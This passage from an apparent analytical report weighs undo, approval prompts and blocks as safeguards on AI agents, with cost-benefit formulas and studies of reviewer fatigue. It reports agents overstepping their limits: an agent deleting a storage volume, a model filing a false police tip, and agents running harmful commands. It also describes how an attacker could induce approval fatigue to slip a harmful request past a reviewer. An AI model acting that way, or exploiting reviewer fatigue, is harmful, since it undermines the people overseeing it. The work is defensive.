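A three-way merge works best in this case. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's change from the colleague's, so it removes the agent's wrong price and keeps the colleague's delivery date. If both had edited the same line, the merge would have stopped and left the document unchanged. Each method behaved consistently across all four variants of a small test file.

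The same problem arose with Git and with SQLite, a small database program. The usual way to undo a Git commit is to move the branch back one commit. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, this drops the colleague's commit from the branch and keeps the agent's. In SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool create a table, added a row as a later user would, and then undid the tool's work by deleting the table, which deleted the row too. In both cases, a check for later changes prevented the loss by postponing the undo.

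Recovery was more precise when the software had recorded the old value of a single database row, because it could restore that value without disturbing later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the software left the newer value in place.

Some undo steps were incomplete even when nobody else was involved. Undoing a commit that had completed a merge restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. Recovering unsaved drafts in browsers was even less predictable. Chromium, Firefox and Safari all lost unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, when the tab closed. All three recovered a draft in a plain text box if the page had saved it after every change. If the page had saved only the first change, reopening the tab in Safari restored only that change.

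Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often undo fails in ordinary use. But they are a good reason to test an undo step before using it to replace an approval prompt, including in cases where someone else has made later edits.

### Leaks, lost backups and late discovery

Actions that send information out still need a check beforehand, because restoring a saved copy cannot reverse a disclosure. After a leak, a company can only limit the damage, for example by replacing a leaked password.

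Backups stored with the data, as PocketOS's were, can be lost along with it. A backup under a separate account costs more to maintain and may take longer to restore, but a single stolen or misused credential can't destroy both the data and the backup.

A recovery window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

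If the website had allowed people to withdraw a tip within 48 hours, that window would have closed 11 weeks before the police heard about the mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. In Philadelphia, the tip went no further because it was labeled as spam, and nobody had to undo anything. For a test that no one is watching closely, blocking form submissions to outside websites would be safer than relying on a recovery window.

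### Does easy undo make people and agents careless?

People who know they can undo an agent's mistakes may check its work less closely. This could offset some of the benefit of undo, but there is little evidence on this. A direct test would compare how carefully people check the same agent's work with and without an undo option.

Yang and colleagues had 37 people use both TaskVM and a conversational interface, and replayed recorded runs so that the agent's results were the same in each. People trusted TaskVM more and felt more able to recover from mistakes with it. Greater trust might lead people to check less, but these ratings don't show that it did. TaskVM also displayed the state of each application next to what the user wanted, so the extra trust may not have come from being able to undo actions.

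One of the 11 tasks in the YoloFS test hints that agents may behave differently when their actions can be undone. The task involved a program that was supposed to optimise code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code decompiled the program to see what it did and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it ran the program, saw that one file was gone and another overwritten, and restored the earlier snapshot. Running the program first was reasonable because the damage was only staged, but the same habit would be dangerous with a tool that has no undo. One task is too little to establish a habit, and in the other ten Claude ran the harmful command even without YoloFS.

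## When is a pause worth its cost?

A pause is worth its cost if it prevents a larger expected loss than it causes in delay, effort and blocked work. For a single action, the comparison depends on eight quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong.
- *L* is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead.
- *d* is the safeguard's catch rate.
- *c* is the cost of the review, which is mostly the reviewer's time.
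- *w* is the cost of each hour of waiting, and *t* is the number of hours.
- *r* is the safeguard's false block rate.
- *V* is the value of a good action.

A pause prevents a loss only if the action is wrong and the safeguard catches it, so the expected saving is *p* × *d* × *L*. Someone pays for the review and the wait whether the action is good or bad. If the action is good, there is also a chance *r* that the safeguard blocks it and its value is lost. The pause therefore pays when

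*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *w* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *V*

Solving for *p* gives the chance of error at which the pause breaks even:

*p*\* = (*c* + *w* × *t* + *r* × *V*) / (*d* × *L* + *r* × *V*)

The pause is worth having if *p* is higher than *p*\*. For very small losses, *p*\* is above 1, which means reviewing the action would cost more than fixing it afterwards, even if the action were certain to be wrong.

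### Two worked cases

Suppose an agent runs into an error and proposes to delete a storage volume that it has not properly identified, much as the PocketOS agent did. Another agent proposes to add a tag to a customer's record. The company values staff time at a dollar a minute. This figure and the others in the example are assumptions.

| | Deleting a volume | Adding a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 10% | 0.1% |
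| Loss, *L* | $50,000 | $20 |
| Catch rate, *d* | 80% | 80% |
| Review, *c* | $2 | $0.10 |
| Waiting, *w* × *t* | $5 | $0.10 |
| False block rate, *r* | 5% | 1% |
| Value of a good action, *V* | $20 | $1 |
| Expected loss prevented | $4,000 | $0.016 |
| Expected cost of the pause | $7.90 | $0.21 |
| Break-even chance of error, *p*\* | 0.02% | 1.3% |

The prompt before the deletion costs about $8 and prevents an expected loss of $4,000. It would still save money if only one such deletion in 4,000 were wrong. The prompt before the tag costs 21 cents and prevents less than two cents of damage.

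Both answers can change. If the company keeps a tested copy of the volume, so that reversing a wrong deletion costs only $80 in staff time, *p*\* rises to 12 percent and a 10 percent chance of error no longer justifies the prompt. If the tagging agent starts getting one tag in 50 wrong, perhaps because somebody reorganised the customer database, its error rate exceeds the 1.3 percent threshold and the prompt becomes worthwhile.

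### When a block is better than a prompt

The deletion prompt is much better than nothing, but a block would be better still. A block stops all actions, wrong or good, so *d* and *r* are both 1, and nobody has to review anything or wait. For each proposed deletion, it would prevent an expected loss of $5,000 and give up $18 of useful work, for a net gain of $4,982. The prompt's net gain is only $3,992, because the reviewer misses one wrong deletion in five. The prompt would be better only if a good deletion were worth about $1,180 or more. The PocketOS agent's task did not require deleting anything, so the value of a deletion was close to zero.

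Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a related result for agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions. As the loss from a mistake grows and everything else stays the same, the best choice can move from going ahead, to checking first, to declining without a check. In their example, an agent remembers a shipping address from sixty days ago, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can reasonably send printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

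An imperfect check is not worth running when the potential loss is very large, because some chance of error remains even after it confirms the address. Suppose the true chance that the address is wrong is 28 percent, and the check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. After a confirming check, the chance that the address is wrong is still about 4 percent. If declining the shipment costs $20, the agent should decline to send anything worth more than about $480 whatever the result, so there is no point in paying for the check. A perfect check, if cheap enough, would be worthwhile however large the loss.

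Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into software called AMV-Guard. In one test they changed only the size of the loss, and the software checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium ones and 62.8 percent of the high ones. Harmful actions went ahead in none of the high-loss cases, compared with 64.2 percent when the software ignored the loss. The safety came partly from inaction, as an approved action ran in only 44 percent of cases in the main test.

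### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Designers were weighing the expected value of letting software act long before today's AI agents. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar unprompted or do nothing. Horvitz calculated the expected value of each option and found the probability at which the two were equal, above which the program should act.

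If the program can also ask the user, this threshold becomes two. LookOut does nothing if the chance that the user wants help is below the lower threshold, acts if it is above the upper one, and asks in between. An unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment, but asking about a wanted appointment is slower than just making it. The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. An unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on other work, so the chance that they want help has to be higher before the program acts.

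The stakes in LookOut were mostly annoyance. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same method to robots that take spoken or written instructions and whose mistakes can injure people. It assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 to asking about an unsafe one, 1 to asking about a clear one and 4 to refusing a clear one. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only if the chance that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 95 percent. It should refuse if that chance is below 40 percent, and otherwise ask.

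In tests with three small language models, CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household tasks, its average loss per instruction was 0.28, while an unguarded agent and two kinds of prompting, one of which told the model the costs, had average losses between 0.57 and 0.83. Each decision took eleven runs of the model instead of one. The extra computation is easy to justify if the action is dangerous but hard to justify if the robot is picking up a cup.

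The threshold also depends heavily on the cost of a question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) simulates a robot arm that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. The right repair costs 1 unit, and the wrong one costs 11 because the robot has to undo it and start again. The person names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15 percent of the time and gives a wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask when its chance of being wrong is above 18 percent. The threshold is 41 percent at 3 units and 76 percent at 6. At 10 units, the robot should never ask.

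These thresholds are high because a wrong repair costs only a few times as much as a question. Wrongly making the deletion in the table costs thousands of times as much as reviewing it, so a prompt is worthwhile there even when an error is very unlikely.

None of the six open models that Pathak and Krishna tested adjusted properly to the penalty for asking a question. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whatever the penalty, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19 to 29 percent of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was not a useful guide either. On failed grasps, Qwen gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 every time, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Stronger models may do better than these small ones, but Derner cites several studies in which telling language models the penalty for errors changed their behaviour too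 little or hardly at all. Having ordinary software calculate the threshold for asking from measured error rates is safer than letting the agent decide when to ask.

### The value of waiting to find out

Environmental economists arrived at a similar rule by asking when it makes sense to develop a natural area that nobody could restore. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that an irreversible choice gives up the chance to use information that arrives later, a loss that is easy to overlook. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, list the conditions for this result. The future benefits must be uncertain, the choice must be irreversible, and waiting must offer a chance to learn more.

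Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old database. If nobody needs it, deleting it now saves $700 in storage, and deleting it next month saves $600. There is a 5 percent chance that the finance team needs it, in which case deleting it costs the company a net $10,000. By the end of the month, the finance team will know whether it needs the database.

The company does better to wait a month and delete the database only if the finance team doesn't need it. That plan has an expected value of 0.95 × $600 = $570. Deleting the database now has an expected value of 0.95 × $700 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $165, so it would be worthwhile if the company couldn't wait.

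Economists call the extra value of being able to learn quasi-option value, and they measure it in two ways. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the best choice available now, which gives $570 − $165 = $405. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) compares waiting with and without new information. If the company waited a month, learned nothing and deleted the database anyway, the expected value would be $70, so this measure gives $570 − $70 = $500.

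That $500 equals *p* × *d* × *L* with a catch rate of 1. The rule for a single action therefore already includes option value, provided that *d* reflects what people can find out during the wait. Adding option value to the rule would then count it twice. Fisher and Hanemann likewise warn against treating option value as a separate benefit when the analysis already allows for learning.

An irreversible action can still be right. In the example, if another month's storage cost more than about $530, the company should delete the database now and accept the risk. Waiting also loses its advantage in several other situations:

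- Nobody will learn anything. If no one tells the finance team about the planned deletion, the month passes and the agent deletes the database anyway.
- The information costs more than it is worth. A two-day investigation makes no sense if it could prevent only an expected loss of $500.
- Only acting will provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company that has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. Similarly, an online shop may have to show a new checkout page to real customers to learn whether it works. This favours acting on a small scale first, for instance by showing the page to 1 percent of visitors.
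- Waiting does irreversible harm of its own. The OECD's example is climate change, which continues while governments wait for better science. For an agent, it might be cancelling a stolen password while a thief is using it.

Economists have disagreed about whether the result holds for choices of degree, such as how many records to delete. Earlier work suggested many exceptions, but Narain and colleagues argue that real exceptions are unusual and probably unimportant in practice. Most agent actions either happen or don't, and economists don't dispute the result for those.

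Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a related argument to design an AI system that tries to preserve people's ability to reach whatever goals they have. The system would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, because obeying at once would end the person's chance to change their mind. In one of their simplified examples, a person chooses the wrong option 10 percent of the time, and the best design asks for one confirmation. If the two answers disagree, the person starts again. The confirmation reduces the chance of a wrong result from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent.

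More confirmations are not always better, even for a person who makes many mistakes, because that person may also fail to confirm a correct order. The example assumes that the person considers each answer afresh. Someone who clicks "yes" out of habit will confirm a wrong order as easily as a right one, so the second click adds almost no protection.

### Many prompts for one reviewer

Approval fatigue makes the catch rate depend on the number of prompts, *n*, so we now write it as *d*(*n*) instead of treating it as a fixed number.

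For each action, let *x* = *p* × *L*, the expected loss if nobody checks it. A company with limited attention should rank its actions by *x* and start prompting from the top. Once there are prompts on the first *n* actions, one more is worth adding only if

*d*(*n* + 1) × *x*(*n* + 1) > *c* + [*d*(*n*) − *d*(*n* + 1)] × (the sum of *x* over the first *n* actions)

Here *c* is the total burden of a prompt, including waiting and false blocks. The left side is the loss that the new prompt prevents. The last term on the right is the extra loss that occurs because adding the prompt makes the reviewer slightly worse at reviewing all the others. This extra loss is greatest when the actions already covered are dangerous.

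Suppose an agent proposes 50 actions a day. Five have an expected loss of $100 each, and the other 45 have an expected loss of $1 each. A prompt costs 20 cents. The reviewer catches 90 percent of wrong actions when there are five prompts a day, and each additional prompt lowers that rate by one percentage point.

Adding a sixth prompt, for one of the $1 actions, would be a mistake. It would prevent 89 cents of expected loss at a cost of 20 cents, but it would also lower the catch rate on the five dangerous actions from 90 to 89 percent, letting through another $5 of expected loss. If the company prompted for all 50 actions, the catch rate would fall to 45 percent and the reviewer would prevent $245 of expected loss a day, compared with $450 when prompted only for the five dangerous actions.

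This is why a team can't choose its prompts by applying the rule for a single action to each action separately. Every prompt in a long list might pass that test while the list as a whole does harm. The result depends on how quickly attention falls, which has to be measured. If the catch rate stayed at 90 percent however many prompts there were, all 50 would be worth having.

Extra prompts also make the queue longer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that work for one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, continue with other parts of its task, or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

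An agent with no other work left follows two thresholds for the number of failed searches, one for asking the person and one for stopping the search while it waits for a reply. In one example, where each period of delay costs 1 unit, an agent waiting for a reply should stop searching after five searches have failed. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If an interruption costs 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. At 8 units it should ask after three failed searches, and at 60 units after six.

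An agent that still has other work to do may do better to ask questions sooner, because it can keep working while it waits. An agent that knows it will need permission to delete something at the end of a task can likewise request approval early, so that the reviewer's delay holds up little work. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

Wang and colleagues also estimate what they call the pairwise price of shared attention, the extra loss when two tasks need the same person. Suppose the person is available half the time, and two tasks are stuck until they get an answer. Each period of delay loses 4 units on one task and 1 unit on the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first. The other task then waits two extra periods on average, at 1 unit each, so the price of sharing is 2 units.

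They used these prices to decide when agents should search, work or ask, and tested the method on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. On average, it cost 18.2 percent less than always asking, 28.7 percent less than searching once and then asking, and 30.6 percent less than asking in random order. Most of this saving came from weighing searching against asking, because a method that did this for each agent separately and ignored the queue came within 1.1 percent of the full method's cost on average. Accounting for the queue made more difference in larger sets, reaching 12.1 percent with 48 tasks.

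In the model, the person answers every question correctly no matter how many there are, so it includes the delay from extra questions but not the loss of attention. A real reviewer is likely to become both slower and less careful as the number of questions grows, which makes the case for asking fewer stronger than it appears from either calculation alone.

### Unknown chances and extreme losses

Companies usually know *p* and *L* only roughly, so the rule is less precise than it looks. This matters less when the chance of error is far from the break-even level. In the deletion example it is 500 times that level, so the estimate could be very wrong without changing the decision. Near the break-even level, small errors in the inputs can reverse the decision, but the two choices then have similar expected costs.

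A good record is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. If an agent has made 300 deletions without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, 50 times the break-even rate of 0.02 percent in the deletion example. A company would need to see about 15,000 deletions without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below break-even. Few companies will ever have such a long record for their most dangerous actions, so having seen no mistakes yet is not enough reason to remove a prompt.

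The agent's own confidence can help decide when to pause if somebody first corrects it to reflect how often the agent is right. For AMV-Guard, this kind of correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.319 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected figures depend on the quality of the cases used to produce them, and new tools or customers may change the error rate.

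The average loss is harder to estimate when a few losses are enormous. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 wrong deletions cost $100 each and the other costs $10 million. The average loss is then about $10,100. But a company that has seen 50 wrong deletions has a 95 percent chance of never having seen the expensive kind, so it would probably put *L* at $100. With the other figures from the deletion example, that estimate gives a break-even chance of error of about 10 percent, instead of the correct figure of about 0.1 percent.

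What the agent could reach with its permissions is a better basis for estimating *L* than past accidents. Even an accurate average can be too low if the worst case would bankrupt the company, because it could not then make up the loss with savings from other days. In that case, narrowing the agent's permissions or blocking the action makes more sense than a prompt that fails to stop one wrong action in five.

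Copies of the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each error causes a greater loss when many happen on one morning than when the same number are spread over a year, because staff who can restore one database in a day can't restore 200.

When many copies of an agent repeat the same error, catching it once can prevent the rest, if the company then stops the other copies. Suppose ten copies propose the same wrong action one after another, and ten reviewers each have a 30 percent chance of catching it. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one reviewer will. This protection requires that the actions be spread out in time and that the reviewers judge them independently. A company can improve its chances of catching the error early by having people check the first few actions after every update, before the remaining copies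 go ahead.

### Losses that fall on other people

A user who applies the rule honestly may still remove a valuable prompt, because some of the harm falls on other people. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance that an agent will send a client's private file to the wrong address. The mistake would cost the user $50 in time and apologies, and the client $5,000. A prompt costs $1 and catches 80 percent of these mistakes. It reduces the user's expected loss by only 20 cents, so the user saves money by switching it off. But it reduces the combined expected loss of user and client by about $20. The client has no say in the decision, just as the car renters and the Philadelphia police had none in the earlier incidents.

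Wang and colleagues, in their work on remembered facts, point out that any figure for the loss reflects a decision about whose losses count. They recommend that people who set the figure by hand document it and have it audited. Deciding whose losses count may matter more than refining the rest of the calculation. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty did justify more conservation, but option value affected the decision considerably less than more conventional valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. A company that measures its agents' error rates carefully but leaves its customers out of *L* will still put too little friction in front of the actions that can hurt them.

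## Do people still read approval prompts after the first few dozen?

Many people no longer read approval prompts after the first few dozen. In a test with more than a thousand participants, most approved a dangerous command even early in a session. Approval prompts are one of the most common safeguards on AI agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked users to approve actions while the agent was working. They also note that one instruction to a coding agent, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of prompts.

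### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study of how well people review these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers ran a seeded test by swapping one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

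The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain only part of this failure. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Asking them fewer questions might have helped but would not have made them dependable reviewers.

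Catch rates this low make the earlier worked examples look optimistic, since those assumed that a person with few prompts to answer would catch 80 or 90 percent of wrong actions. Some prompts would still be worthwhile. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the prompt before deleting a storage volume would prevent an expected loss of $680 at a cost of about $8. Even at 5 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of $250. But a company that relied on that prompt alone would lose the volume in most cases where the agent was wrong.

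The fall from 17 to 5 percent is less certain than the overall figure because Anthropic does not say how many testers are behind either percentage or how it chose when to make the swap. If the swap came after a fixed time, people who clicked quickly would have answered more prompts by then. The late group would have contained more testers who were careless from the start, and the fall would exaggerate how much any one person's attention declined.

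The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Some may have read the command, recognised the danger and approved it anyway. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40 percent of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, which may have made some more careful and others keener to finish the coding. Developers working on their own live database might well do better than 13.6 percent.

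Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study when it made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default for most plans, and reported that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Counting refusals leaves little room for bias, but choosing the commands and test environment leaves more. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a programmer's commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but wants more independent confirmation of a different claim, that auto mode stops attackers from hijacking an agent with hidden instructions.

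### What an approval rate can show

In ordinary use, people approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure had risen to 97 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

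A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, one of them harmful, and two reviewers each refuse 30, for an approval rate of 97 percent. The first reads every request and refuses the harmful one, along with 29 that would have wasted time. The second reads nothing, refuses 30 at random, and has a 3 percent chance of stopping the harmful one.

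The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have improved, or the users who objected most often may have switched to other modes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, since a decline could mean they are giving in rather than the agent getting better. It recommends planting known errors to get direct evidence, as Anthropic did with its testers.

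Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans, but a plan also gives them more to object to. It might be too complicated or leave out a feature, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. Refusing to let an agent run the tests rarely achieves anything. We therefore can't infer from the difference how many harmful commands users approved.

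*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 code reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests, or proposed sets of code changes, from AI agents. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 between the earliest and latest tenths of the reviews.

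Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. The number of reviews a person had done predicted approval better than the date did, and the pull requests did not get smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

But these results could also mean that the agents' code improved, since reviewers would approve better code more often and have less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality and accept that they cannot rule this out. Even in the last tenth of reviews, their reviewers approved only 42.4 percent. People also set aside time to review a pull request, whereas an approval prompt usually interrupts another task.

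### What users say about their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them, and 20.6 percent approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think that figure is probably an underestimate, since people were reporting on themselves.

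About 77 percent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 64 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. Focusing on requests that look dangerous would be a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that people notice them. However, most of Anthropic's testers approved a command chosen to be clearly dangerous.

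*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading passwords. Of these developers, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review. The share was similar among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code (61 percent) and those who did not (67 percent). Developers can therefore check an agent's code carefully and still approve its actions without close review, even though a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the finished code.

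Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and get more prompts. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers.

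Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of what has changed) were less likely to approve without scrutiny destructive commands, changes to live systems and access to sensitive data. These are correlations in a volunteer sample, so they can't show that inspecting diffs makes anyone more careful.

People who stop reading prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2 percent said they interrupted or redirected agents during their work. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often than others did. Interrupting can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it would probably not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

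### Habituation

Habituation is a decline in a person's response to something that keeps appearing without consequence. It differs from tiredness, because a developer can be alert and concentrating on a hard problem while clicking through prompts about it. Each harmless prompt makes the next one seem more likely to be harmless, until approving becomes automatic.

The habit can also carry over from other software. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog that varied in features such as the politeness of the request and the text on the buttons. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the long contract that people click past when installing a program, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to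 consent. The researchers used response times and whether users opened the help pages to help separate considered answers from automatic ones.

Habits like this might explain why Anthropic's testers missed so many dangerous commands early on. People who work with computers have dismissed thousands of dialogs before they see an agent's first approval prompt. But Anthropic did not test this explanation, and the testers might instead have missed the commands because they had nothing to lose.

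A bad experience seems to restore attention only briefly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether people caught hidden defects in an agent's work after the agent had failed in an obvious way. When the hidden defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the drop is a reason to doubt that a near miss will keep users alert for weeks. Participants who had missed a defect were often highly confident, so they had no reason to slow down.

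### When almost every alarm is false

Even someone who never got used to approval prompts would find it hard to review actions that are nearly always fine. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the agent asks about every action, 999 of every 1,000 prompts are false alarms.

A filter that decides which actions need a prompt improves this proportion. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, and the filter flags a share *d* of the harmful ones and *r* of the harmless ones, the share of prompts that are true alarms is

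*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

The table shows the result for four invented cases, with *p* at one in 1,000.

| Filter | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Prompts per 1,000 actions | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rough | 80% | 10% | 101 | 1 in 126 |
| Good | 90% | 1% | 11 | 1 in 12 |
| Very good | 90% | 0.1% | 2 | about 1 in 2 |

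The filter's false alarm rate matters most because the vast majority of actions are harmless. In its earlier report, Anthropic measured an automated reviewer that blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of a small set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. If one action in 1,000 was harmful and a person was asked about every action the reviewer blocked, about one prompt in six would involve a harmful action.

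Nobody knows how often agents propose harmful actions in general. If the rate were around one in 1,000, to use an illustrative figure, someone who answers 50 unfiltered prompts a day would see a harmful one about once every 20 working days. Reviewers would get almost no practice at spotting harmful actions, and between those cases, approving without reading would give the right answer every time.

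Skipping the prompts may even be reasonable. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, a user spends about 2 hours and 47 minutes reading for each harmful action that comes up. That is too much if the worst outcome is an hour spent redoing the agent's work, but very little if it is the loss of a company's customer records. However, someone who reasonably skims prompts on a hobby project may keep doing so when the agent gains access to something valuable.

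### The effort of reading

Ten seconds is also an optimistic estimate for a complicated command. The user has to stop their own work, remember what the agent was trying to do and figure out what the command would change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 percent of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

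*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that every prompt draws on, and concludes that safety is greatest when the agent refers only some of its actions to a person. The earlier calculation with 50 actions a day gave the same result, but it assumed that attention declines. Anthropic's figures of 17 and 5 percent suggest that the decline is real, but they are too coarse to show how many prompts it takes to begin.

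Attackers could exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects some attacks to induce it deliberately. For example, an attacker who controlled a web page might get an agent to make 60 harmless requests before the harmful one. A catch rate averaged over whole sessions would then overstate the protection, because the harmful request would arrive when the user was paying least attention.

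### Prompts that people cannot understand

Reading a prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. Zhong and colleagues, who built the staging filesystem YoloFS, collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 31 of those the prompt gave the user too little information.

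One such prompt is a request to run "python3 setup.py". This looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the old and new words. The prompt displayed the whole script, but only someone fluent in shell could have checked it quickly. Reducing the number of prompts would not help a user who can't understand the ones that remain.

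In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything automatically. Some reports had both problems, so the two counts overlap. These 80 cases don't show that people fail to read prompts, because there were no prompts to read. Zhong and colleagues think users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. If so, fatigue is an indirect cause.

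The reports can't show how often a prompt fails, because few people post about a harmful command they noticed and refused. They do show that lapses in user review are rarely the only cause. Model mistakes were a factor in 168 of the 290 reports, and failures of the surrounding software, such as a filter that blocked one deletion command but not another, were a factor in 218.

Users may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73 percent of respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 63 percent had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

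### Warnings that people heed

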